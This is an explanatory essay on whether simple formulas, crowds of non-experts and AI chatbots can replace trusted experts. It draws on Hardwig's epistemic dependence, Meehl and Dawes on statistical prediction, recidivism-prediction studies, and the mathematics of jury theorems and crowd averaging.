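# Can crowds and machines replace trusted experts?

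## What does it mean to trust an expert, and what would replace that trust?

Experts are people whose training, evidence and practice let them answer questions in their field much more reliably than most others can. Patients, courts, investors and governments act on expert advice every day, usually without a way to check it. Philosophers study this reliance as part of social epistemology, the theory of how people gain knowledge through one another. Psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied it by building substitutes for experts and comparing the results.

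Suppose a woman has had a sore throat for four days. She can see a doctor. She can estimate how likely a bacterial infection is with a symptom score, counting one point each for fever, swollen neck glands, coated tonsils and the absence of a cough. She can describe her throat on a patients' forum and do what most of the replies recommend. Or she can ask an AI chatbot. All four routes may lead to the same advice, to rest and wait, so the advice alone gives her little idea which route deserves her trust.

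Many people now have this choice. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 US adults found that 85% get health information at least sometimes from health care providers, 66% from people with a similar health issue, 60% from major health websites and 22% from AI chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports the answers of 3,488 adults to a different question in June 2026. Of these, 34% ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes, including 25% who use one to work out what is causing their symptoms and 15% who use one before seeing any expert, to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

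### Believing without the evidence

If the woman takes her doctor's word that she has a virus, she holds a belief for which she has no evidence of her own. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that such a belief can still be rational. In his view, it is enough that she has good reasons to believe that her doctor has good reasons to believe it.

B's reasons, though, are evidence about A. They show that A has trained, has looked at the throat and has done whatever inquiry the question requires. They don't make the case for p any stronger than it was before B heard of A's findings. A chain of such reliance must also end with someone who holds the actual evidence, since if everybody believed p only because somebody else did, nobody would have grounds for it.

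B may not have done the inquiry and may be unable to do it, judge A's evidence or even understand that evidence. Hardwig said he was in this position with relativity physics, because he could not follow the mathematics. His main argument for calling such beliefs rational is that the alternative is absurd. If rational belief required having the evidence oneself, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each person could hold a smaller share of the evidence. In *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, Dan Hicks (2023) says that reading all of Wikipedia, which is only a brief, non-technical summary, would take about 143 years of full-time work.

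Hardwig went further, arguing that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A patient who reads up on her condition and overrules her doctor replaces a tested judgement with a crude one. She may raise objections, but only someone with the doctor's competence can tell whether they are any good. If she asks a second doctor about the first, she still has to trust an expert. Hardwig did allow a layperson to refuse to defer on finding that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving way to pressure from the profession. Where the best experts disagree, he thought the layperson should suspend judgement or admit to choosing on some non-rational basis.

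Those exceptions all concern honesty and bias, but Hicks's main example concerns neither. During the AIDS crisis the activists of ACT-UP, most of whom had no scientific training, made themselves experts in the science of the disease. Hicks argues that the public health authorities they confronted were competent but unresponsive to the activists' concerns, and so did not deserve their trust. Hicks prefers to describe reliance on experts as a division of labour in which each side knows things the other doesn't. That seems right about AIDS, where patients knew what living with the illness was like. It is a weaker objection to Hardwig on the narrow question of whether a given throat infection is bacterial.

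Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then analysed the data to isolate 47 relevant events. Hardwig wrote that many co-authors will not know how a given number in such an article was obtained. He argued that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community as a whole knows it but no single member does.

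### Who counts as an expert

Hardwig identified experts by their sustained and systematic inquiry, which makes error less likely. He avoided defining them by the truth of their views, since nobody could then say who the experts were on an open question. Neil Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) defines experts as people who have far greater capacities or far more evidence than others in some domain, and who therefore answer its questions significantly more reliably. Most sides in the debate could accept this definition.

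An expert has to know much more about a subject than most people do. *What Do Experts Know* points out that anyone who has taken a college chemistry course knows more chemistry than most people, but few such students are chemistry experts. An expert also has to be able to answer a broad range of questions. Thomas Grundmann argues in *Experts* that reliability alone can't be the test, because someone who suspends judgement on nearly everything makes few mistakes but is of no use to anyone with a question. Grundmann also requires a minimum level of competence. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer for his time, even though he did not know that the earth goes round the sun. Franz Gall, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, was never an expert at it, because nobody can do that competently.

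Grundmann describes a man called Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, Andrew, who is a world-famous mathematician and immediately answers any mathematical question Max has. Max can therefore give correct answers across the whole subject, and he would rank with professionals on a test that scored only answers. Grundmann thinks Max is clearly not an expert. On his account, an expert has more of the field's evidence than most people, reasons from it better, and is reliable for those reasons. Grundmann does not require experts to be able to explain why they are right. He counts the Indian mathematician Ramanujan as an expert, even though Ramanujan reached correct solutions without having proofs.

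Reputation is a poor substitute for any of this, because a successful charlatan has it and an unrecognised genius does not. A credential is better evidence, but it records only that someone met a standard in the past. Diederik Stapel, a prominent Dutch social psychologist, had credentials, awards and research funding. Duygu Uygun Tunç recounts in *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise* that he would design an entire experiment and then invent the data instead of running it. Journals retracted 59 of his papers. He had the knowledge and skill of an expert, and his skill helped him avoid suspicion because his invented results agreed with the leading theories. Uygun Tunç concludes that an expert must be a reliable informant, someone who answers competently, honestly and completely when consulted. This is the sense of reliability that matters to a person taking advice, since a patient gets only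 what the doctor tells her.

### The trusted-expert model and its substitutes

Few patients measure their doctor's reliability. They rely on the trusted-expert model, in which institutions certify experts and everyone else accepts the experts' judgement without checking it. A medical school trains the doctor, and an examining board certifies that the training worked. Colleagues criticise the doctor's work and the research behind it. The doctor then advises the public, and if the advice is negligent, a court can award damages and a licensing body can end the doctor's career. Each step gives the patient the kind of second-hand reason Hardwig describes, a reason to think that the doctor has good reasons.

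Grundmann argues that a layperson's justification for trusting science depends almost entirely on how the institution selects its members. At its best, science admits people with training or talent, stays open to different positions and methods, makes its members compete, rewards critical thinking and uses agreement among independent judges as its standard. Laypeople lose this justification when those conditions fail, as they did in Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko. Levy doubts that outsiders can tell when this has happened, even with the five tests that the philosopher Alvin Goldman devised for choosing between rival experts.

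An expert-free judgement is one that a formula, a crowd or an AI system makes without a recognised expert deciding the case. A formula, such as the throat score, turns a few facts into a number by a fixed rule. A crowd needs aggregation, a way to combine many judgements into one, such as an average, a vote or a market price. Aggregation works because different people's errors cancel out, so it does little to reduce correlated errors, which are mistakes that many people share. An AI system such as a chatbot draws on patterns in an enormous body of text and accepts almost any question in ordinary language.

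Experts still play a part in all of these. Doctors chose the signs in the throat score and compared them with laboratory results, and the text behind a chatbot includes much medical writing. Hardwig's chain still has to end with people who hold the evidence. But the patient's reason for belief changes. She can have reasons to believe that a points score matches laboratory results often enough, but not that it has good reasons for classing a throat infection as bacterial, because a score has no reasons. The evidence for that match comes from a test record that most patients have never seen.

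People mix their sources. More than half of the Americans who use AI for health information do so before or after seeing a doctor, according to a West Health-Gallup survey reported in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). Among those who had used it in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not.

A layperson with a good chatbot is in much the same position as Max. By Grundmann's standard, pairing a layperson with a chatbot creates no new expert. Uygun Tunç first asks what competence a question requires, then who or what has it, which might be one person, a person with a computer or a whole research team. Working scientists, after all, rely on instruments and colleagues they do not fully understand. Both views can be right about Max. His answers are as good as Andrew's while he can reach Andrew by phone, but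 he cannot notice when Andrew makes a mistake and could not carry on without him.

### Four questions in one

Arguments about replacing experts often conflate four questions: whether an answer is accurate, whether its user can tell that it is, who is accountable for errors, and who will produce new knowledge.

Accuracy is the easiest to study. Researchers can collect a few hundred sore throats with known laboratory results and count how often the doctor, the score, the forum and the chatbot get them right. Someone who defends a substitute because its results are acceptable is making a claim about accuracy. That claim may well be true, but it doesn't answer the other three questions.

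A source can be right 95% of the time and still give its users no way to tell when it is wrong. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Two Polls Find Declining Trust In and Use of AI in Gathering Health Information by Patients* reports that half of Americans find it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate. The Pew Research Center found that people who get health information from health care providers rate it as highly accurate, and that users of other sources are less likely to say the same of theirs. But these ratings are impressions, as are those reported by Kikuchi and colleagues, who found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health find the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% find it somewhat helpful. A patient may well find a wrong answer helpful if it is clear and reassuring.

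Experts can also be held responsible for their errors. A doctor who misses an abscess behind the tonsil may face a complaint or a lawsuit. If forty strangers on a forum miss it, none of them took on the case, and a patient who acts on a chatbot's reply alone may find that no professional made the decision. Americans seem reluctant to give up human control of the final decision. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims with no human review, while 46% wanted it to have no part in those decisions. About 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment. Doubts about accuracy may explain these answers as much as any wish for someone to hold responsible.

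New knowledge hardly matters to a patient with a sore throat today, but it matters over decades because existing knowledge goes out of date. William Bugg, one of the 99 physicists, told Hardwig that another group would probably have a better technique within three years and that the article would lose its general interest within five. The throat score will need retesting if the bacteria or the patients change. Somebody has to do that work and pass on the knowledge needed for it to successors. This includes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn mostly by practising alongside those who have it.

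### Local and global optima

People often express the worry about future knowledge in the language of optimisation. Suppose a walker in thick fog wants to reach the highest point of a landscape but can feel only the slope underfoot. The walker steps uphill and stops when every step leads down. If the heights along a path are 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 9 and 6, a walker who starts at the left end climbs from 2 to 5 and stops. The 9 is four steps further on, but the walker never reaches it because the path first goes down through 3 and 1.

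The 5 is a local optimum, the best option within reach of small changes, while the 9 is the global optimum, the best over the whole range. If f(x) is the value of option x, then x is a local optimum when f(x) ≥ f(y) for every neighbouring option y, and a global optimum when f(x) ≥ f(y) for every option y. Where the walker ends up depends on the starting point and step length. A walker who could move four places at a time would get from the 5 to the 9 in one step.

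Debates about experts use this picture in two ways. The first is to describe a search that gets stuck on a lower peak. The forum post *energy landscapes of experts* applies this idea to referrals, turning the landscape upside down so that the searcher sinks into valleys. Someone looking for the best specialist asks one practitioner for a name, then asks that person for another. People recommend those they respect, usually from their own school, so each referral leads deeper into the school where the search began. A search that starts with the wrong acquaintance may end with a leading authority on crystal healing. The post proposes judging experts by many criteria at once, by analogy with neural networks, where extra dimensions open paths between valleys. It offers no data on real referrals. Still, it challenges Hardwig's claim that a layperson who picks a lesser expert does better than one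 who relies on lay judgement, because that claim holds only if the search began among real experts.

The other use concerns groups. Suppose a patients' forum is valuable because its members write up their own cases. A member who asks a chatbot instead saves an evening, and one missing account makes almost no difference. If every member does the same, the new accounts stop and everyone has less to draw on, possibly including the people who train the next chatbot. "Local" here means that no member can do better by changing course alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, while "global" refers to what would be best for the community over time. Formal models of collective search, in which many researchers explore one landscape together, combine the two uses, but the two uses describe different problems. The patient passed from one crystal healer to the next does not know that a better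 option exists, and better information could help her find it. The forum's members may already know what they are losing, and would need some reward or rule that made writing worth each member's time.

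## When does a simple formula judge better than an expert?

Researchers have compared experts with rules like the throat score for almost a century. The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl found for their 1996 paper, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, dates from 1928, when a sociologist named Burgess studied 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much less accurate at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

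### Meehl's comparison

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies to find out how best to turn facts about a person into a prediction. Under the clinical method, a trained person considers the facts, sometimes with colleagues, and makes a prediction. Under the statistical method, the prediction comes from an equation or table, so the same facts always lead to the same prediction. Those facts can still be an expert's impressions. A 1941 scale for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy used 30 ratings, including psychiatrists' readings of a patient's character. The scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, while the psychiatric staff correctly predicted 52%.

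The clinicians always had the facts used in the equation, and in several studies they had more. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only a student's aptitude test score and school grades. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about topics such as hobbies and siblings, and an interview with the student. Their forecasts of first-year grades were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men. Meehl counted only one study as a win for the clinicians, and a later critic showed that it should have been counted as a tie.

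*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. In an earlier summary of the same project, Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies that favoured the formula, 8 that favoured the clinicians and 64 that showed little difference. A study counted as favouring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The clinicians' training and experience made almost no difference.

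Grove and Meehl credit ties to the formula because it usually costs less. If only accuracy matters, they should count as ties, which means that formulas seldom do worse than clinicians and do clearly better up to half the time. The 8 exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a type of case that should be left to clinicians. The review left out some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict and the formula could not. That kept the comparison fair, but it also means the review can't show whether experts are good at knowing when not to predict.

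### Adding up without weighing

Statisticians normally choose the weights in an equation by finding those that best fit past outcomes. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, called the result a proper linear model. In an improper model the weights come from somewhere else, such as intuition or chance, or they are all equal. With equal weights, experts choose the variables and decide whether each one counts for or against, and the rest is addition:

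score = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ

Here each z is how many standard deviations a person is above or below average on one variable. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. Without this conversion, a test marked out of 800 would far outweigh a grade average marked out of 4.

Suppose three people apply for one college place, and the teachers believe that test scores, school grades and references all predict success. The average applicant has a test score of 600, grades of 3.4 and a reference rated 6. The standard deviations are 50, 0.2 and 1.

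| Applicant | Test | Grades | Reference | Sum of z-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 650 | 3.5 | 6 | 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 |
| Owen | 600 | 3.8 | 7 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Dina | 700 | 3.1 | 5 | 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

Owen gets the place. If the teachers think the test deserves double weight, the scores become 2.5, 3 and 1.5, and the order stays the same. It also stays the same if they double the weight of the grades or the references instead. With other applicants the order might change, but Dawes showed that changes in weights usually matter less than people expect. For example, if X and Y are unrelated variables, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though each gives double weight to a different variable. On this scale, 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

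Dawes even predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. In a sample of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, but only 2 of the 30 happy couples did. He also gathered results from several harder tasks, and the table below shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes for four of them. The "model of the judge" is an equation that imitates the judge's own past decisions, and the last column shows how fitted weights did on cases that weren't used to fit them.

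| What the judges predicted | Judges | Model of the judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the average judge every time. They also did better than fitted weights at predicting student grades, where researchers had only 90 students and 10 variables. Weights fitted to such a small sample reflect chance patterns that don't recur, and Dawes put the minimum at 15 to 20 cases per variable. Fitted weights did much better than equal weights in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores. Grove and Meehl also found that fitted weights worked best across all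 the studies they collected. Equal weights are therefore most useful where good records are scarce.

None of these correlations is high. A dean told Dawes that a formula with a correlation of 0.4 was hardly worth having, even if the admissions committee managed only 0.2, because "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in students' later ratings and the committee for 4%. Nobody had shown that any of the other 84% could be predicted.

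### Why consistency helps

The model of the judge uses only information the judge has, and it copies the judge's own policy. It still did better than the judge in every row of the table. In the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's psychiatric study, the models of 26 out of 29 clinicians were more accurate than the clinicians.

For example, an admissions officer who has just read about a brilliant test-taker might look mainly at test scores on Monday and choose Dina. On Thursday, after a meeting about lazy students, the same officer might look mainly at grades and choose Owen. The files haven't changed, so at least one of these choices must be wrong. An equation fitted to hundreds of the officer's decisions captures how the officer weighs scores and grades on average, without the day-to-day swings.

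A little algebra gives the size of the loss. Write the officer's judgement as J = M + e, where M is the officer's average policy and e is a swing unrelated to both the policy and the outcome Y. Then

corr(J, Y) = corr(M, Y) × SD(M) / SD(J)

where SD is the standard deviation. The swings make J vary more than M, so the last fraction is below 1 and the judgement is always less accurate than the policy behind it, provided the policy has any value. If the swings vary as much as the policy does, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and a policy with a correlation of 0.50 yields judgements with a correlation of 0.35. The Illinois judges scored 0.33 and their models 0.50. Averaging the opinions of many judges removes much of the same noise.

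The models of the judges worked because the judges knew which facts to look at and whether each one counted for or against, not because they knew how much each fact mattered. Dawes tested this by giving the variables random weights and keeping only the direction of each one, so that higher grades always counted in a student's favour. On average, the random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges.

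A formula can still depend on considerable expert knowledge. In a study that Dawes describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival once a researcher combined them in an equation.

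### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula that has been right about a man for months predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, so the clinician should overrule it.

Nobody disputes this case, but Meehl replied that clinicians in mental health rarely have evidence like a broken leg, which is easy to establish and almost settles the question. They usually have an impression that a patient is different, and they form such impressions too often.

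Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 70 right, and an expert reverses 20 of the predictions. If the expert has no special ability to spot errors, about 14 of those 20 were right before the reversal and 6 were wrong, so the total falls from 70 to 62. To break even, the expert has to choose cases in which the formula is wrong half the time, although it is wrong only 30% of the time overall. Genuine broken legs easily meet that standard, but a vague sense that someone is unusual probably doesn't.

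The research supports Meehl here, though indirectly. In most of the 136 studies the clinicians had information that the formula lacked, so they could have noticed decisive facts, yet they did better than the formula in only 8. Sarbin's counsellors had met the students in person, but this did not make them more accurate. Those studies covered ordinary cases, however, so their averages are weak evidence about a rare emergency in which one fact outweighs everything else.

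People also notice a formula's mistakes more readily than the mistakes it prevents. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors. As far as he knew, nobody had ever found a clinician who did better. Exceptions to a formula can also be unfair. A college that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent must turn away someone with a higher score, whose talents it may never have looked for.

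### Volunteers against court software

In a 2018 study, people with no training seemed to predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, asked 400 online volunteers to make the same prediction about real defendants from Florida. Each volunteer read 50 short descriptions listing facts such as age, sex, current charge and previous offences. Individual volunteers were right 62% of the time. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), pooling their answers raised this to 67%, against 65.2% for COMPAS, but the difference was not statistically significant. A formula with only two variables, age and number of prior convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

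Dressel concluded that the result cast doubt on the whole effort to predict reoffending. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), objected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The volunteers saw only facts that predict crime, with none of the distracting material in a real case file. They learned after each answer whether it was correct, and earned a $5 bonus for getting more than 65% right. Several of these critics had spent much of their careers developing and studying risk assessment tools, so they had an interest in defending them, but other researchers could test their objection.

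*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) compared 645 volunteers with COMPAS. Under conditions like those of the original study, the results were nearly the same, with volunteers right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Volunteers then predicted which defendants would be rearrested for violent crime, as only 11% were. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, and volunteers who received feedback were right 83% of the time. Volunteers without feedback reached only 60% because they kept overestimating the danger, even though the instructions repeatedly gave them the true rate.

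Anyone who predicted that no defendant would be rearrested would also score 89%, so Lin and colleagues also measured how well people and formulas ranked defendants by risk. One test used records of people on probation, about 9% of whom later went back to prison, and gave the volunteers ten further risk factors, such as work and drug use. The half of the group that volunteers considered riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The half that an existing risk tool ranked highest contained 74%, and a model that the researchers fitted themselves reached 80%. When given only a few simple facts, volunteers had ranked people about as well as the formulas did. The extra facts helped the volunteers little but improved the fitted model.

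Dressel and Farid's volunteers therefore did well under conditions that courts seldom provide. Neither experiment tested judges, who have legal training and much longer files. But judges may never learn what happened to the people they released, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments, feedback corrected the tendency to overestimate risk.

### When to trust intuition

Feedback is also central to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement. As a young man in the Israeli army, he had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, until results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often thought of a single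 plan, imagined how it would play out and acted on it, with good results. Kahneman and Klein concluded that both had been right about the people they studied.

They argue that skilled intuition is recognition. A cue brings back something the expert has learned, though the expert often cannot name it. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Interviewers later identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

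People develop this kind of skill only if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and they have long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess, firefighting and the care of newborns meet both conditions, but picking individual stocks fails the first. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

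An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, because a baseless intuition can feel like a sound one. The same professional may be skilled at one task and have little skill at another. Kahneman and Klein count medicine as a fairly regular environment, yet they list throat infections among the areas where formulas beat clinicians by the widest margins. One plausible reason is that most sore throats get better anyway, so a doctor who guesses wrong may never find out.

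On this account, formulas do best where the cues are weak and people use them inconsistently. They can also do better than people where the situation is almost perfectly predictable and the main danger is a lapse of attention, as with automatic trains at airports. But a formula needs the right variables, a measurable outcome and a body of similar past cases, and experts supply much of this.

Choosing an outcome to predict is hard. In most of the data that Lin and colleagues used, a new arrest counted as reoffending, so a person who committed a crime and escaped arrest was recorded as not reoffending. Dressel and Farid noted that black Americans are almost four times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for drug offences, which means that a formula trained on arrests partly predicts what the police will do. Someone also has to record the outcome. Goldberg could test his clinicians only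 because hospital staff had diagnosed all 861 patients from fuller information.

Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep checking whether a formula has gone out of date, but they warn that operators become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions.

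## When does a crowd of non-experts match an expert?

At a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, visitors paid sixpence each to guess how much a fat ox would weigh once a butcher had slaughtered and dressed it, with prizes for the best guesses. In *Vox Populi* (1907), the statistician Francis Galton analysed the 787 usable entry cards. Half of the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, and some were much further out. Yet the median, or middle guess, was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the 1,198 pounds Galton reported as the ox's weight.

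The mean guess was even closer to the ox's weight than the median. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found copying errors. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, which only one competitor guessed exactly. The median guess was 1,208 pounds and the mean was 1,197.

Galton thought the average competitor knew about as much about oxen as the average voter knows about most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), a reader in Cornwall, disagreed in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspecting that most people who entered such contests were butchers, farmers or others whose work with cattle included judging the animals' weight. Galton did not separate their guesses from the rest, so although the ox contest is good evidence that averaging works, it is weak evidence that a crowd of non-experts can match an expert.

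### Counting votes

For yes-or-no questions, the basic result is much older. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that votes on a question with one right answer. If n people vote (n being odd), each is right with probability p and their votes are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. If p is above ½, P rises towards 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

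A voter who is right 55% of the time is barely better than a coin flip. A majority of three such voters is right 57% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. The majority of 101 would beat an expert who was right 80% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 101 is right 16% of the time.

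Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Even jurors who vote in secret and never speak to one another hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar misleads most of them together. Dressel and Farid's volunteers had a similar problem when they predicted reoffending. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority was right 67% of the time. It would have been right about 86% of the time if their errors had been independent, but all twenty had read the same few facts, which were sometimes misleading.

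Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, let people's reliability vary with the situation. Suppose the evidence is sound in 90% of trials, and each juror is then right 60% of the time. In the other 10% it is misleading, and each juror is right only 40% of the time. Across all trials, a single juror is right 58% of the time and a majority of 101 jurors about 88%, but no jury, however large, can do better than 90%, because that is the share of trials in which the evidence is sound.

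### Averaging guesses

When people estimate a quantity, their guesses can miss in opposite directions and partly cancel. Write θ for the truth, xᵢ for each person's guess and c for the mean of the n guesses. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − c)²

The squared error of a crowd's average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance, which measures how widely they spread. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 130 and 150, so the mean is 110. The individual squared errors average 1,100 and the variance is 1,000, so the crowd's squared error is 100.

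| Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 900 | 1,600 |
| 90 | 100 | 400 |
| 130 | 900 | 400 |
| 150 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| Average | 1,100 | 1,000 |

The crowd's squared error is 1,100 − 1,000 = 100, so it misses by 10, while a typical member misses by about 33. The person who guessed 90 did as well as the crowd, but nobody could have known in advance whom to pick.

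Despite the minus sign, more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate only if it doesn't come with worse individual guesses. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises Page for arguing that large diversity implies a small error. In the example, if the last person guesses 190 instead of 150, the variance more than doubles, from 1,000 to 2,100, but the average individual squared error also rises, to 2,500, and the crowd now misses by 20.

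The identity holds for any set of numbers, including forecasts from several AI models, as *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) notes. It guarantees that the crowd does at least as well as its average member, which is a low standard if the average member knows very little. How close the crowd comes to the truth depends on whether the guesses centre on it, and *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) reports that in typical data they do not. The paper also describes much of the evidence for wise crowds as anecdotal, such as the story of Galton's ox.

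### How many people match one expert?

Suppose for now that the guesses centre on the truth. If each layperson's errors have standard deviation σ and are independent of everyone else's, the mean of n guesses has an expected squared error of σ²/n. An expert who typically misses by 20 has an expected squared error of 400. A layperson who typically misses by 60 has one of 3,600, so averaging nine laypeople's guesses reduces it to 400 and matches the expert.

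Correlated errors change this calculation. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. The expected squared error of the mean becomes σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, so the crowd is worth only as many independent judges as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| People in the crowd | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

At a weak correlation of r = 0.1, a thousand people count as about ten independent ones. Matching the expert then takes 81 laypeople, instead of the nine it would take if they were independent. At r = 0.2, a crowd of any size counts as at most five, so it cannot match the expert. Adding one person who reads different sources can therefore help more than adding hundreds who read the same ones.

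Adding more people to a crowd does not remove a bias they share. If people overestimate by 15 on average, the mean of a million guesses will still be about 15 too high.

### Seeing other people's guesses

People usually know something about what others think before they answer. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how this knowledge affects estimates among 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. Each student sat alone at a computer and answered six questions five times each, estimating quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's guesses for another two, and no information about others' guesses for the remaining two. The experimenters paid them for every guess within 40% of the truth, with the highest payment for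 guesses within 10%, so nobody earned anything simply by conforming.

Students who saw other people's guesses made guesses that were closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. As the range of guesses narrowed, the true answer ended up nearer its edge, and sometimes outside it. The students also grew more confident. This is a problem for anyone who consults a panel, because close agreement among confident people looks like a sign that they are right.

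The students' first guesses were not especially accurate as a group. For Switzerland's population density, the mean guess was 2,644 people per square kilometre and the median was 130, against a true figure of 184. The mean was so high because a few people guessed enormous numbers. On three of the six questions, the median was more than 50% too low. Lorenz and colleagues measured the crowd by its geometric mean, which treats guessing half the true figure and guessing double it as equally large errors. That suits questions where people are unsure how many zeros the answer has, but Galton's crowd did best with the ordinary mean. A researcher who chooses the type of average after seeing the answer can make many crowds look accurate.

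The identity also allows a more favorable reading of the Zurich result. If the variance of the guesses falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. Becker (2018) notes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that a reanalysis of the students' data found this drop in individual error. Seeing other guesses made the typical student more accurate, though it did little for the group.

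Becker and colleagues later showed, in an experiment first published in 2017, that seeing other people's answers can also improve a group's estimates. People answered estimation questions, saw the answers of their neighbours in an online network and then revised their own. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the group's estimates became more accurate. In centralised networks, where one person's answers reached far more people than anyone else's, the estimates were as likely to get worse as to get better.

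Their explanation starts from a simple model in which each person takes a weighted average:

new guess = a × own guess + (1 − a) × average of neighbours' guesses

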